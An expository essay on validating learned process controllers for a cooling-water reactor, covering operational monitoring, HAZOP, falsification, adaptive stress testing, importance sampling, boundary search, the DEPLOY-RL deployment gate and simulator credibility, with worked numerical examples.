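In a sketch in its 2019 specification, ISO expects the average distance between unintended behaviours to rise as developers correct problems, drop when they add a function, and then rise again. In a plant, fouling or a new supplier can cause a similar drop without any change to the software.

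### Monitoring in operation

In 2022, ISO added a clause to ISO 21448 on what to observe after customers start using a system and how to evaluate and resolve the problems that appear.

At the cooling-water station, a useful warning sign would be the pumps slowing while the reactor's coolant valve is almost fully open. Either measurement may be normal alone, but together they suggest that the station's controller is treating demand as low while the reactor needs more water. Engineers can search for such contradictions every week without knowing their cause in advance.

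Disagreement between operators and the controller is another signal of a possible unknown scenario. *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict* (Wen, 2023) uses simulated process equipment to analyse cases in which people and automatic controllers interpret the same process differently or take conflicting actions. It finds that such conflicts are closely associated with faults and failures, so an operator who switches the controller off may have noticed a broken sensor rather than a new scenario. Engineers should investigate in either case. The operators' phone calls during Yokogawa's field test provided this kind of information.

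Monitoring works better for a fleet than for a single plant. Suppose a hazardous scenario occurs once in every 100 years of operation. A fleet of 1,000 cars will encounter it about ten times in its first year, and the manufacturer can correct the software in every car after the first incident. A single plant has about a 1% chance of encountering it in a year, and when it does, there will be no earlier case to learn from, so the protection has to work the first time.

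### What a HAZOP would find

Plants already have a method for identifying hazards in advance, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of engineers and operators goes through a plant section by section, combining guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. For each resulting deviation, they discuss its possible causes, its consequences and the existing safeguards.

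For the pipe that brings cooling water to the reactor, combining "less" with "flow" gives the deviation "less flow". The team might list a failed pump, a blocked filter and a half-closed valve as causes, but would probably not think of a controller that slows the pumps because four other units are idle. They would still find that less flow overheats the reactor, and would check the low-flow alarm and the trip. The reactor can therefore be protected against a cause that nobody identified.

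The team would get the frequency wrong, though, because it would count only the causes on its list. Teams also usually discuss one deviation at a time, so they can miss a combination of two small ones. A guide word only prompts a question. In the air separation explosion at Bintulu, the guide word "as well as" would have led a team to ask what else might enter with the air, but somebody would still have had to think of smoke from forest fires.

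ISO names HAZOP as one of several methods that can increase confidence in a driving system. An annex to the 2019 specification also uses guide words, such as "false recognition", "misjudgment" and "slip", to work out how drivers might misuse a system.

A team can apply the method to a learned controller's outputs as well as to the pipes. The reactor's controller has only two outputs, the feed valve and the coolant valve. Each valve can be too far open or too far closed, or move too early or too late, which makes eight single deviations and 16 pairs. The team can simulate each single deviation and pair from many tank states and check that the trip keeps the temperature below 110 °C, without knowing what would make the controller act that way. This check would have identified the half-dead catalyst case, in which the trip worked but the tank still exceeded its limit.

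A car also has few outputs, essentially steering, braking and acceleration. But whether hard braking is safe depends on who is nearby, so developers can't evaluate the outputs without evaluating the traffic.

### Does a fenced plant have fewer unknowns?

A process plant arguably has fewer unknown hazardous scenarios than a public road. Almost anything can appear on a road, while most disturbances reach a plant through a limited number of pipes, cables and people, and instruments record much of what happens. Engineers can also use physics to calculate limits on what happens next in a plant, but not on what a pedestrian might do. If 10% of the feed in the example reactor is unreacted when the feed is closed, the remaining reaction can warm the tank by at most 10 °C, whatever caused the upset.

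A fence around a plant does not keep out smoke or a new impurity in the feed, and nobody can see the catalyst aging. The 10 °C limit also holds only for the reaction the engineers know about. At T2 Laboratories, investigators found that a second reaction, between sodium and the solvent, had begun at about 200 °C and released still more heat. They concluded that the company had not recognised the danger of a runaway reaction.

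A plant probably has fewer unknown hazardous scenarios than a city street, but its owner has far less experience from which to estimate how many remain. Inexpensive laboratory tests can supply some of the missing evidence. A chemist can heat a small sample of the reactor's contents well beyond 110 °C and record any further release of heat. The investigators ran such tests on T2's recipe after the explosion and detected the second reaction.

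## Searching a simulator for failures

A laboratory test can show what the reactor's contents might do when they overheat, but engineers need a simulator to find out what the learned controller will do. Most possible simulator runs would end without a failure, so search methods use the results of earlier runs to choose the next one, or deliberately make rare disturbances more common.

Finding a failure and estimating how often failures occur are separate tasks, and four common methods differ in which of them they can do:

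| Method | What the engineers get | Failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | A run that breaks a stated requirement | No |
| Adaptive stress testing | The most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure | Only the probability of that one sequence |
| Importance sampling | An estimate of how often failures occur | Yes, if the disturbance probabilities are right |
| Boundary search | A map of where runs change from pass to fail | Only after adding how often each condition occurs |

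### Falsifying a timed requirement

Falsification is a search for inputs that make a simulated system violate a stated requirement. Software has to check the requirement after every run, so testers often write it in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about values over time. A three-hour run of the example reactor might have to satisfy this formula, with T in °C and times in minutes:

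G[0,180] (T < 105) and G[0,160] (T > 95 → F[0,20] (T < 90))

G means "at every moment in this interval" and F means "at some moment in this interval". The tank must therefore stay below 105 °C for the whole run, and whenever it is above 95 °C it must fall below 90 °C within the next 20 minutes.

Testers calculate each run's robustness, the margin by which it satisfies the requirement, which is negative if the run violates it. This guides the search towards failures, whereas a yes-or-no result wouldn't show which passing runs came closer to failing. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard rules for calculating it. "Always" takes the lowest margin in its interval, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins. "If A, then B" takes the larger of the margin by which A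 is false and the margin by which B is true.

Suppose the tank warms to 98 °C and stays there. The first half of the requirement has a margin of 105 − 98 = 7, and the second half has a margin of max(95 − 98, 90 − 98) = −3. The smaller margin is negative, so the run fails, although the tank never came near its trip.

The search also needs a model of the disturbances. In the invented model used here, the search makes three choices every ten minutes, which gives 18 sets of choices per run. The last column uses the exposures from the earlier sections, and a year contains 52,560 ten-minute steps.

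| Disturbance | Choices at each step | Probability at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-water temperature | Falls 1 °C, stays the same, rises 1 °C | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Feed surge | Starts or does not | 4 in 52,560 that it starts |
| Loss of cooling water | Starts or does not | 0.2 in 52,560 that it starts |

Falsification ignores the probabilities and works like this:

1. Choose a starting state and a sequence of disturbances.
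2. Simulate the reactor with the learned controller in charge and the trip disabled, so that a peak of 106 °C and one of 120 °C get different scores.
3. Calculate the robustness of the run.
4. Change the sequence. Keep a change that lowers the robustness, and occasionally keep one that raises it, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
5. Stop when the robustness is negative or the budget of runs is used up.

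This version of step 4 is simulated annealing, which Müller and colleagues compare with two other general-purpose optimisers. None of the three requires knowledge of how the controller works inside, which suits a learned rule. But a search that finds no violation within its budget doesn't show that none exists.

A run that never goes above 95 °C satisfies the second half of the requirement without testing the recovery. Müller and colleagues had the same problem with the rules for ships, because two ships that never meet can't break a rule about giving way. They score the condition and the response separately, so the search first looks for an encounter and only then for a wrong response by the ship. On the reactor, it would first look for a run that takes the tank above 95 °C and then for one that keeps it there.

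They also require the other ship to obey its own rules, so that any violation is the tested ship's fault. The equivalent for a plant is to keep the disturbances inside the controller's domain. Otherwise the search would almost immediately report a fouled jacket combined with warm water, which no controller could handle at full production.

Müller and colleagues add the failing scenarios they find to training, and report that the ship then followed the rules more consistently. A plant's developers could do the same, but they would need a new search afterwards, because failures used in training are no longer independent tests.

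### The most likely route to failure

A falsifier might find that the reactor overheats after two feed surges and a loss of cooling in the same hour. That is a real weakness, but those events may never occur together in the plant. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

Researchers first developed the method for aircraft collision avoidance. According to Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues (2024), in *GOOSE*, others later applied it to an automated car at a pedestrian crossing. A search agent chooses the disturbance xₜ at each step, the simulator moves forward, and the controller responds. The agent's total reward for a run is

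sum of ln p(xₜ) − penalty

where p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance. The penalty is zero if the run ends in failure. Otherwise it is large, and it grows with the distance from failure. The agent learns by reinforcement learning or a tree search. It first learns to cause failures, because of the penalty, and then to cause them with less unusual disturbances.

In the disturbance model above, a rise in water temperature is eight times less likely than no change. A run with six rises is 8⁶ = 262,144 times less likely than a run with no disturbances, and a run with a loss of cooling is less likely by almost the same factor, 262,800. If five small rises were enough to trip the reactor, adaptive stress testing would report that more likely sequence instead of the already familiar cooling failure.

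This result depends on the probabilities, which wrongly treat each step as independent. Water that has started to warm on a summer afternoon usually keeps warming. If one rise made the next 50% likely, six rises in a row would be only about 84 times less likely than six quiet steps. The independent model therefore makes an ordinary afternoon seem far rarer than it is.

Ransiek and colleagues warn that search agents in traffic may behave in ways that no tested system could cope with, which makes the situations unrealistic. *GOOSE* controls another vehicle's whole path as a smooth curve with five control points, limits that vehicle's acceleration and steering, and reruns the complete scenario after each change. It doesn't look for the most likely failure, but its smooth curve would help here, because five points on such a curve describe a warm afternoon better than 18 independent jumps.

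Even when the probabilities are accurate, the most likely sequence may account for only a tiny part of the risk. Suppose any five rises among the 18 steps cause a trip. There are 8,568 ways to place them, all equally likely, and the method is designed to report only one. An engineer who took its probability as the failure rate would underestimate that rate by a factor of more than 8,000.

### Failure rates from biased tests

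Importance sampling estimates the rate itself. The testers run disturbances much more often than they really occur, then give each failure less weight to correct for this. If p(x) is the real probability of a run and q(x) its probability in the biased tests, then

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over failed runs of p(x) ÷ q(x)

where n is the number of runs.

A three-hour run of the reactor has a 0.2 × 3 ÷ 8,760 = 0.0000685 chance of including a loss of cooling. The testers raise this to 50%. Each run with a loss then has a weight of 0.0000685 ÷ 0.5 = 0.000137. If 150 of 1,000 runs end in a cooling failure that trips the reactor, the estimate is

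150 × 0.000137 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0000205 trips per run

A year contains 2,920 such runs, so this is 0.06 trips a year. The earlier demand-rate calculation gave the same figure for cooling losses (0.2 × 0.30). Without the bias, the testers would have needed about 7.3 million runs to see 150 of these trips.

The earlier demand rate was 0.1 a year, however, because feed surges add 0.04. The biased tests left surges at their natural frequency, so the 500 runs without a cooling loss have less than a 1% chance of containing a surge that trips the reactor. The testers will therefore almost always report 0.06 a year. In the rare case that they see such a surge, its weight is about 2 and the estimate rises to nearly 6 trips a year. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average over many repetitions is exactly right, but nearly every single estimate is too low.

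In the best-known use of the method in driving, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated traffic around an automated car (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). Most vehicles behaved normally most of the time, but a neural network learned when one of them should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability.

Ordinary training failed because danger is rare in traffic, so uncritical moments far outnumbered the useful ones in the training data. Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments. In one experiment this discarded 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

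On a simulated two-lane motorway, the car crashed in 0.32% of the tests with biased traffic. After weighting, this result matched the crash rate in normal traffic of 1.58 per 10 million tests. Reaching the same precision took about 91,000 tests with biased traffic and 190 million with normal traffic, roughly 2,100 times as many.

They also drove a real car on two test tracks and inserted virtual traffic into what its software perceived. The estimate reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other; with normal traffic, it would have taken more than 20 million on each. These ratios of about 100,000 to one cover only the number of tests, not the work of training the traffic.

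In one failed variant of the method, the traffic learned only from tests it had generated itself. It caused more and more crashes during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. A tester who watched only the number of crashes would have thought the method was improving. Feng and colleagues also varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, leaving out factors such as weather.

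The same group has since separated the two tasks. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests. The first is a pass-or-fail test of basic skills, such as handling a cut-in, and it leaves out trivial cases and cases where no car could avoid the collision. The second estimates the crash rate by importance sampling.

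The second test needs simulated human drivers who also crash about as often as real ones. Liu and colleagues give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle. They then repeatedly adjust the probabilities of different human errors until the mix of crash types resembles real statistics.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It had 6 of the 14 skills and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The two results support each other here, but a car could have all 14 skills and still crash too often because it keeps getting into situations that require them.

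A single reactor has no comparable statistics for this adjustment. Its demand rate, here the frequency of cooling water failures, must be estimated from four recorded losses. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed, but adding biased runs doesn't make that estimate more certain.

### Finding the boundary between pass and fail

A boundary search looks for the conditions at which the controller starts to fail, whereas the previous methods look for failures or count them. The search puts most of its runs near that boundary instead of spacing them evenly.

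The search usually relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried run and also how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar conditions give similar results. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, give the prediction for a new condition e as

mean = k (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(e, e) − k (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kᵀ

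Here y lists the results so far, and K contains the assumed similarity between each pair of tested conditions. The row k contains the similarity between e and each tested condition, k(e, e) is the variance before any test, σ² is the noise in the results, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the engineers vary only the cooling left after a partial failure, and measure how far the tank stays below 105 °C. With 250 kW left, the tank overshoots by 6 °C. With 450 kW, it stays 12 °C below. The engineers assume no noise, an initial uncertainty of 10 °C, and a similarity of exp(−d² ÷ 5,000) between two conditions d kW apart. A common rule is to run next where

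2 × uncertainty − distance of the predicted margin from zero

is largest:

| Cooling left | Predicted margin | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 kW | −6.0 °C | 0 °C | −6.0 |
| 300 kW | −3.5 °C | 7.9 °C | 12.4 |
| 350 kW | 0.8 °C | 9.8 °C | 18.8 |
| 400 kW | 7.2 °C | 7.9 °C | 8.7 |
| 450 kW | 12.0 °C | 0 °C | −12.0 |

The next run therefore uses 350 kW. The engineers add its result, recalculate the table and repeat. They could have guessed 350 kW themselves with only one variable, but not with five or six.

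The method relies on the assumption that the margin varies smoothly. If the learned controller has a narrow weakness at 430 kW, the model will predict a comfortable margin there, and the search may never test that point. Some runs should therefore be random or evenly spaced, regardless of their score.

### DEPLOY-RL on a paper machine and Tennessee Eastman

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference IJCAI, tests this approach directly on continuous processes, using a boundary search to decide whether a plant should install a particular trained controller.

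The decision starts from a "deployment contract". The contract specifies the distribution of conditions the controller must handle (here 70% normal and 30% stressful), the highest acceptable failure probability (5%), the error level of the statistical guarantee (10%), and a fallback controller.

Each simulated run gets a score:

score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time as a share of the run)

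Tail risk measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are. A run fails if it scores below 0.8, and a controller is unsafe if more than 5% of its runs under the contract fail.

For each controller, the procedure has these steps:

1. Search for the boundary at which the score crosses 0.8. The rule for choosing the next run is like the one above, with an extra term that favours conditions common under the contract.
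2. Summarise the results and give them to a neural network, trained on 200 other controllers, which predicts the controller's risk r.
3. Add a safety margin m, obtained from 500 calibration controllers whose true status is known from fresh runs under the contract.
4. Deploy the controller if r + m is at most 5%. Reject it if r alone is above 5%. Otherwise abstain and use the fallback.

The calibration controllers came from 18 training configurations, each repeated with about 28 random starting points. The prediction error is defined as zero for a safe controller and 1 − r for an unsafe one. The margin m is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors, so about 90% of the errors are at most m.

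Jang and colleagues tried this on a company's simulator of a paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process with its 21 standard disturbances. They compared it with 14 alternatives, including ordinary controllers, learned controllers trained with safety constraints, and other gates, meaning procedures that decide which controllers to deploy. These are some of the averages over both processes:

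| Method | Deployed controllers that were unsafe | Controllers given a decision |
|---|---|---|
| PID control | 22.3% | 94.1% |
| Robust model predictive control | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| Learned controller with a recovery mode | 10.6% | 85.2% |
| Gate based on a grid of tests | 13.0% | 77.0% |
| Gate based on adaptive stress testing | 9.2% | 81.4% |
| Gate based on several neural networks | 8.6% | 79.8% |
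| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |

The 88.6% "given a decision" includes rejections, so DEPLOY-RL deployed a smaller share. The unsafe share was slightly lower on the paper machine (3.7%) than on Tennessee Eastman (5.1%). Without the option to abstain, it rose to 16.4%, so much of the benefit comes from abstaining.

That comparison omits the closest competitor, a gate that uses nearly the same boundary search but doesn't favour common conditions. When Jang and colleagues set the methods to decide on the same 85% of controllers, the unsafe deployment rate was 7.2% for this gate and 4.8% for DEPLOY-RL. The gate needed 185 runs per controller, compared with 152 for DEPLOY-RL. DEPLOY-RL is about twice as efficient as the methods that needed 280 to 320 runs, as the paper claims, but it needs only 18% fewer runs than this gate.

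The 152 runs also cover only the boundary search. Jang and colleagues consider 500 fresh runs enough to label one calibration controller reliably, so labeling all 500 calibration controllers takes 250,000 runs. If each run simulates 48 hours, as their Tennessee Eastman runs do, a simulator that is a thousand times faster than real time needs 12,000 hours on one processor.

### What the 10% guarantee covers

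Jang and colleagues prove that the probability of deploying a controller and finding it unsafe is at most 10%. This is a joint probability over all controllers that go through the procedure, while the 4.4% is a share of the deployed controllers only. If the procedure examined 1,000 controllers and deployed 200, of which 80 were unsafe, the joint probability would be 8%. That would satisfy the guarantee even though 40% of the deployed controllers were unsafe.

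If only 8% of all the controllers are unsafe, even a gate that deploys every one of them satisfies the guarantee. The low share of unsafe controllers in the experiments is therefore a measured result, and the proof doesn't show that it will hold elsewhere.

The safety margin can also be too large even when the network's predictions are accurate. Suppose a controller fails in 20% of runs and the network predicts exactly 20%. Because the controller is unsafe, its error counts as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, although the prediction was perfect. If 50 of the 500 calibration controllers are unsafe and have predicted risks below 95%, the margin exceeds 5% and the rule doesn't allow any controller to be deployed. The rule might therefore give no usable answer for a plant whose training procedure produces many mediocre controllers.

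The guarantee is about a population of controllers, but a plant installs only one. It requires that controller to be a random draw from the same population as the calibration controllers. Engineers usually train several controllers, compare them and install the one with the best results, and the paper lists such selection among the things that break the assumption.

The meaning of "failure" matters even more for the example reactor. The paper machine's limits are product tolerances of ±2% for the paper's weight per unit area and ±1.5% for its moisture. Exceeding them spoils paper, which is expensive but doesn't injure anyone. The stresses on that process were sensor noise, delay and drift, but didn't include the loss of a pump or a steam supply.

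A composite score can also hide a short, dangerous event. If the reactor spent two minutes of an eight-hour run above 110 °C, and the violation rate is the share of time outside the limits, the first term would lower the score by only 0.002. The tail-risk term might make the event visible in the score, depending on how the engineers scale it. I would treat any run that exceeds 110 °C as a failure, whatever its score.

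The 5% limit is also too high for a dangerous upset. If the contract described ordinary operation in eight-hour runs, a controller that failed in 5% of them would fail about 55 times a year. That rate may be tolerable when the failure is damp paper, but the reactor's trip needed a demand rate of about 0.1 a year.

The results also depend on how well the contract matches real conditions. When conditions departed from it by 10%, the unsafe share rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. At 30%, the share reached 19.4%, or 9.2% if the engineers kept recalibrating with recent data. In a plant, fouling alone might cause a departure of that size.

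Abstaining doesn't guarantee safety either. The fallback in the experiments was a stricter version of robust model predictive control, and the ordinary version had an unsafe share of 11.2% in the same comparison.

### Whether to believe the simulator

All of these methods inherit the simulator's errors. To address this, the EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles require a manufacturer that relies on simulation to show that its tools are credible. The manufacturer must explain what the tools can do, how closely they reproduce real measurements, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the domain and tests they are used for.

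A crude simulator can still help find faults. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) cites work in which even low-fidelity simulation exposed bugs in a robot's navigation. But it adds that a simulation has to represent the real world accurately before its results count as valid tests. Estimating a failure rate requires even greater accuracy, because a small error in the physics can move many runs across the limit.

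Engineers usually check such a model as Jang and colleagues checked the paper-machine simulator, by comparing its output with held-back production data. The two matched, including in the spread of values and the response to step changes. But production data contain little abnormal operation, so the match is weak evidence of the simulator's accuracy under the stressful conditions that the boundary search mostly tests.

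Plant models are weakest in abnormal operation partly because of this shortage of data. Suppose the reaction rate doubles every 8 °C in the real tank but every 10 °C in the simulator, and the two rates match at 85 °C. At 86 °C, they differ by less than 2%, which ordinary instruments would hardly detect. At 105 °C, the real reaction is 41% faster. Data from years of steady operation at 85 °C could fit either doubling interval equally well.

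The physics can also change completely, and the normal model may lack the equations for a liquid that boils, a pipe that flows backwards or a vessel that runs empty. Borghesan and colleagues found the common simulation packages weak on abnormal operation, and point out that operators handle such events largely with on-off actions, such as stopping a machine or diverting a flow. They add that someone has to keep updating the model as the plant deteriorates, and that a new plant may need long test campaigns before it has a good model.

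### Controller failure or model error

Search methods make this problem worse, because they look for anything that produces a bad score. If the simulator has a flaw that lets the tank overheat impossibly fast, a good falsifier will probably find it. Engineers can use several checks to decide what a reported failure means:

| Check | Points to the controller | Points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the controller's moves | It opened the feed valve while the tank overheated | Its moves were sensible |
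| Repeat the run with other controllers, including one that knows the disturbances in advance | Another controller avoids the failure | None does, so the plant lacks capacity or the model is wrong |
| Check the heat and material balances | They add up | The tank gained more heat than its reactants could release |
| Vary the uncertain constants | The failure remains | It disappears after a small change |
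| Repeat the run in a more accurate simulator | The failure remains | It disappears |

The fourth check is often inconclusive. Suppose the tank peaks at 107 °C in the original run, and at anything from 103 to 114 °C when the engineers vary the reaction rate within its measured uncertainty. They need a better measurement of the reaction rate before they retrain the controller.

Shahrooei and colleagues build the last check into the search. They use two or three simulators of different accuracy, and choose each new run by how much information it should provide for the computing time it takes. They link the results with a Gaussian process, assuming that the more accurate simulator's result is a multiple of the less accurate one's plus a correction that varies with the conditions. The search records which simulator produced each failure. Engineers should still repeat any failure from a less accurate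 simulator in the best one they have.

The opposite error, in which a simulator wrongly shows a success, is harder to notice because people investigate apparent failures but not apparent successes. If a simulator of T2's reactor had left out the second reaction, no search in it would have found that reaction. False successes are more likely when a controller is tested in the simulator used to train it, since it may have learned to rely on the simulator's mistakes.

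Jang and colleagues recommend running a new controller in shadow mode first, where it receives live measurements but doesn't control the plant. Shadow mode has the same limit as replaying a recorded upset, because the plant never responds to the controller's outputs.

A small test on the real plant gives more information. The reactor's operators could switch off the learned controller, hold the feed steady and reduce the cooling by 10%, or 50 kW, for ten minutes. The tank should warm by about 1.5 °C. If it warms by 3 °C, the simulator is wrong about the heat transfer, the valve or the heat capacity. But even at the end of this test, the two reaction rates above would differ by less than 3%, so the engineers couldn't tell which one is right at 105 °C. They would have to measure the rate at that temperature in the laboratory, on a sample small enough to overheat safely.
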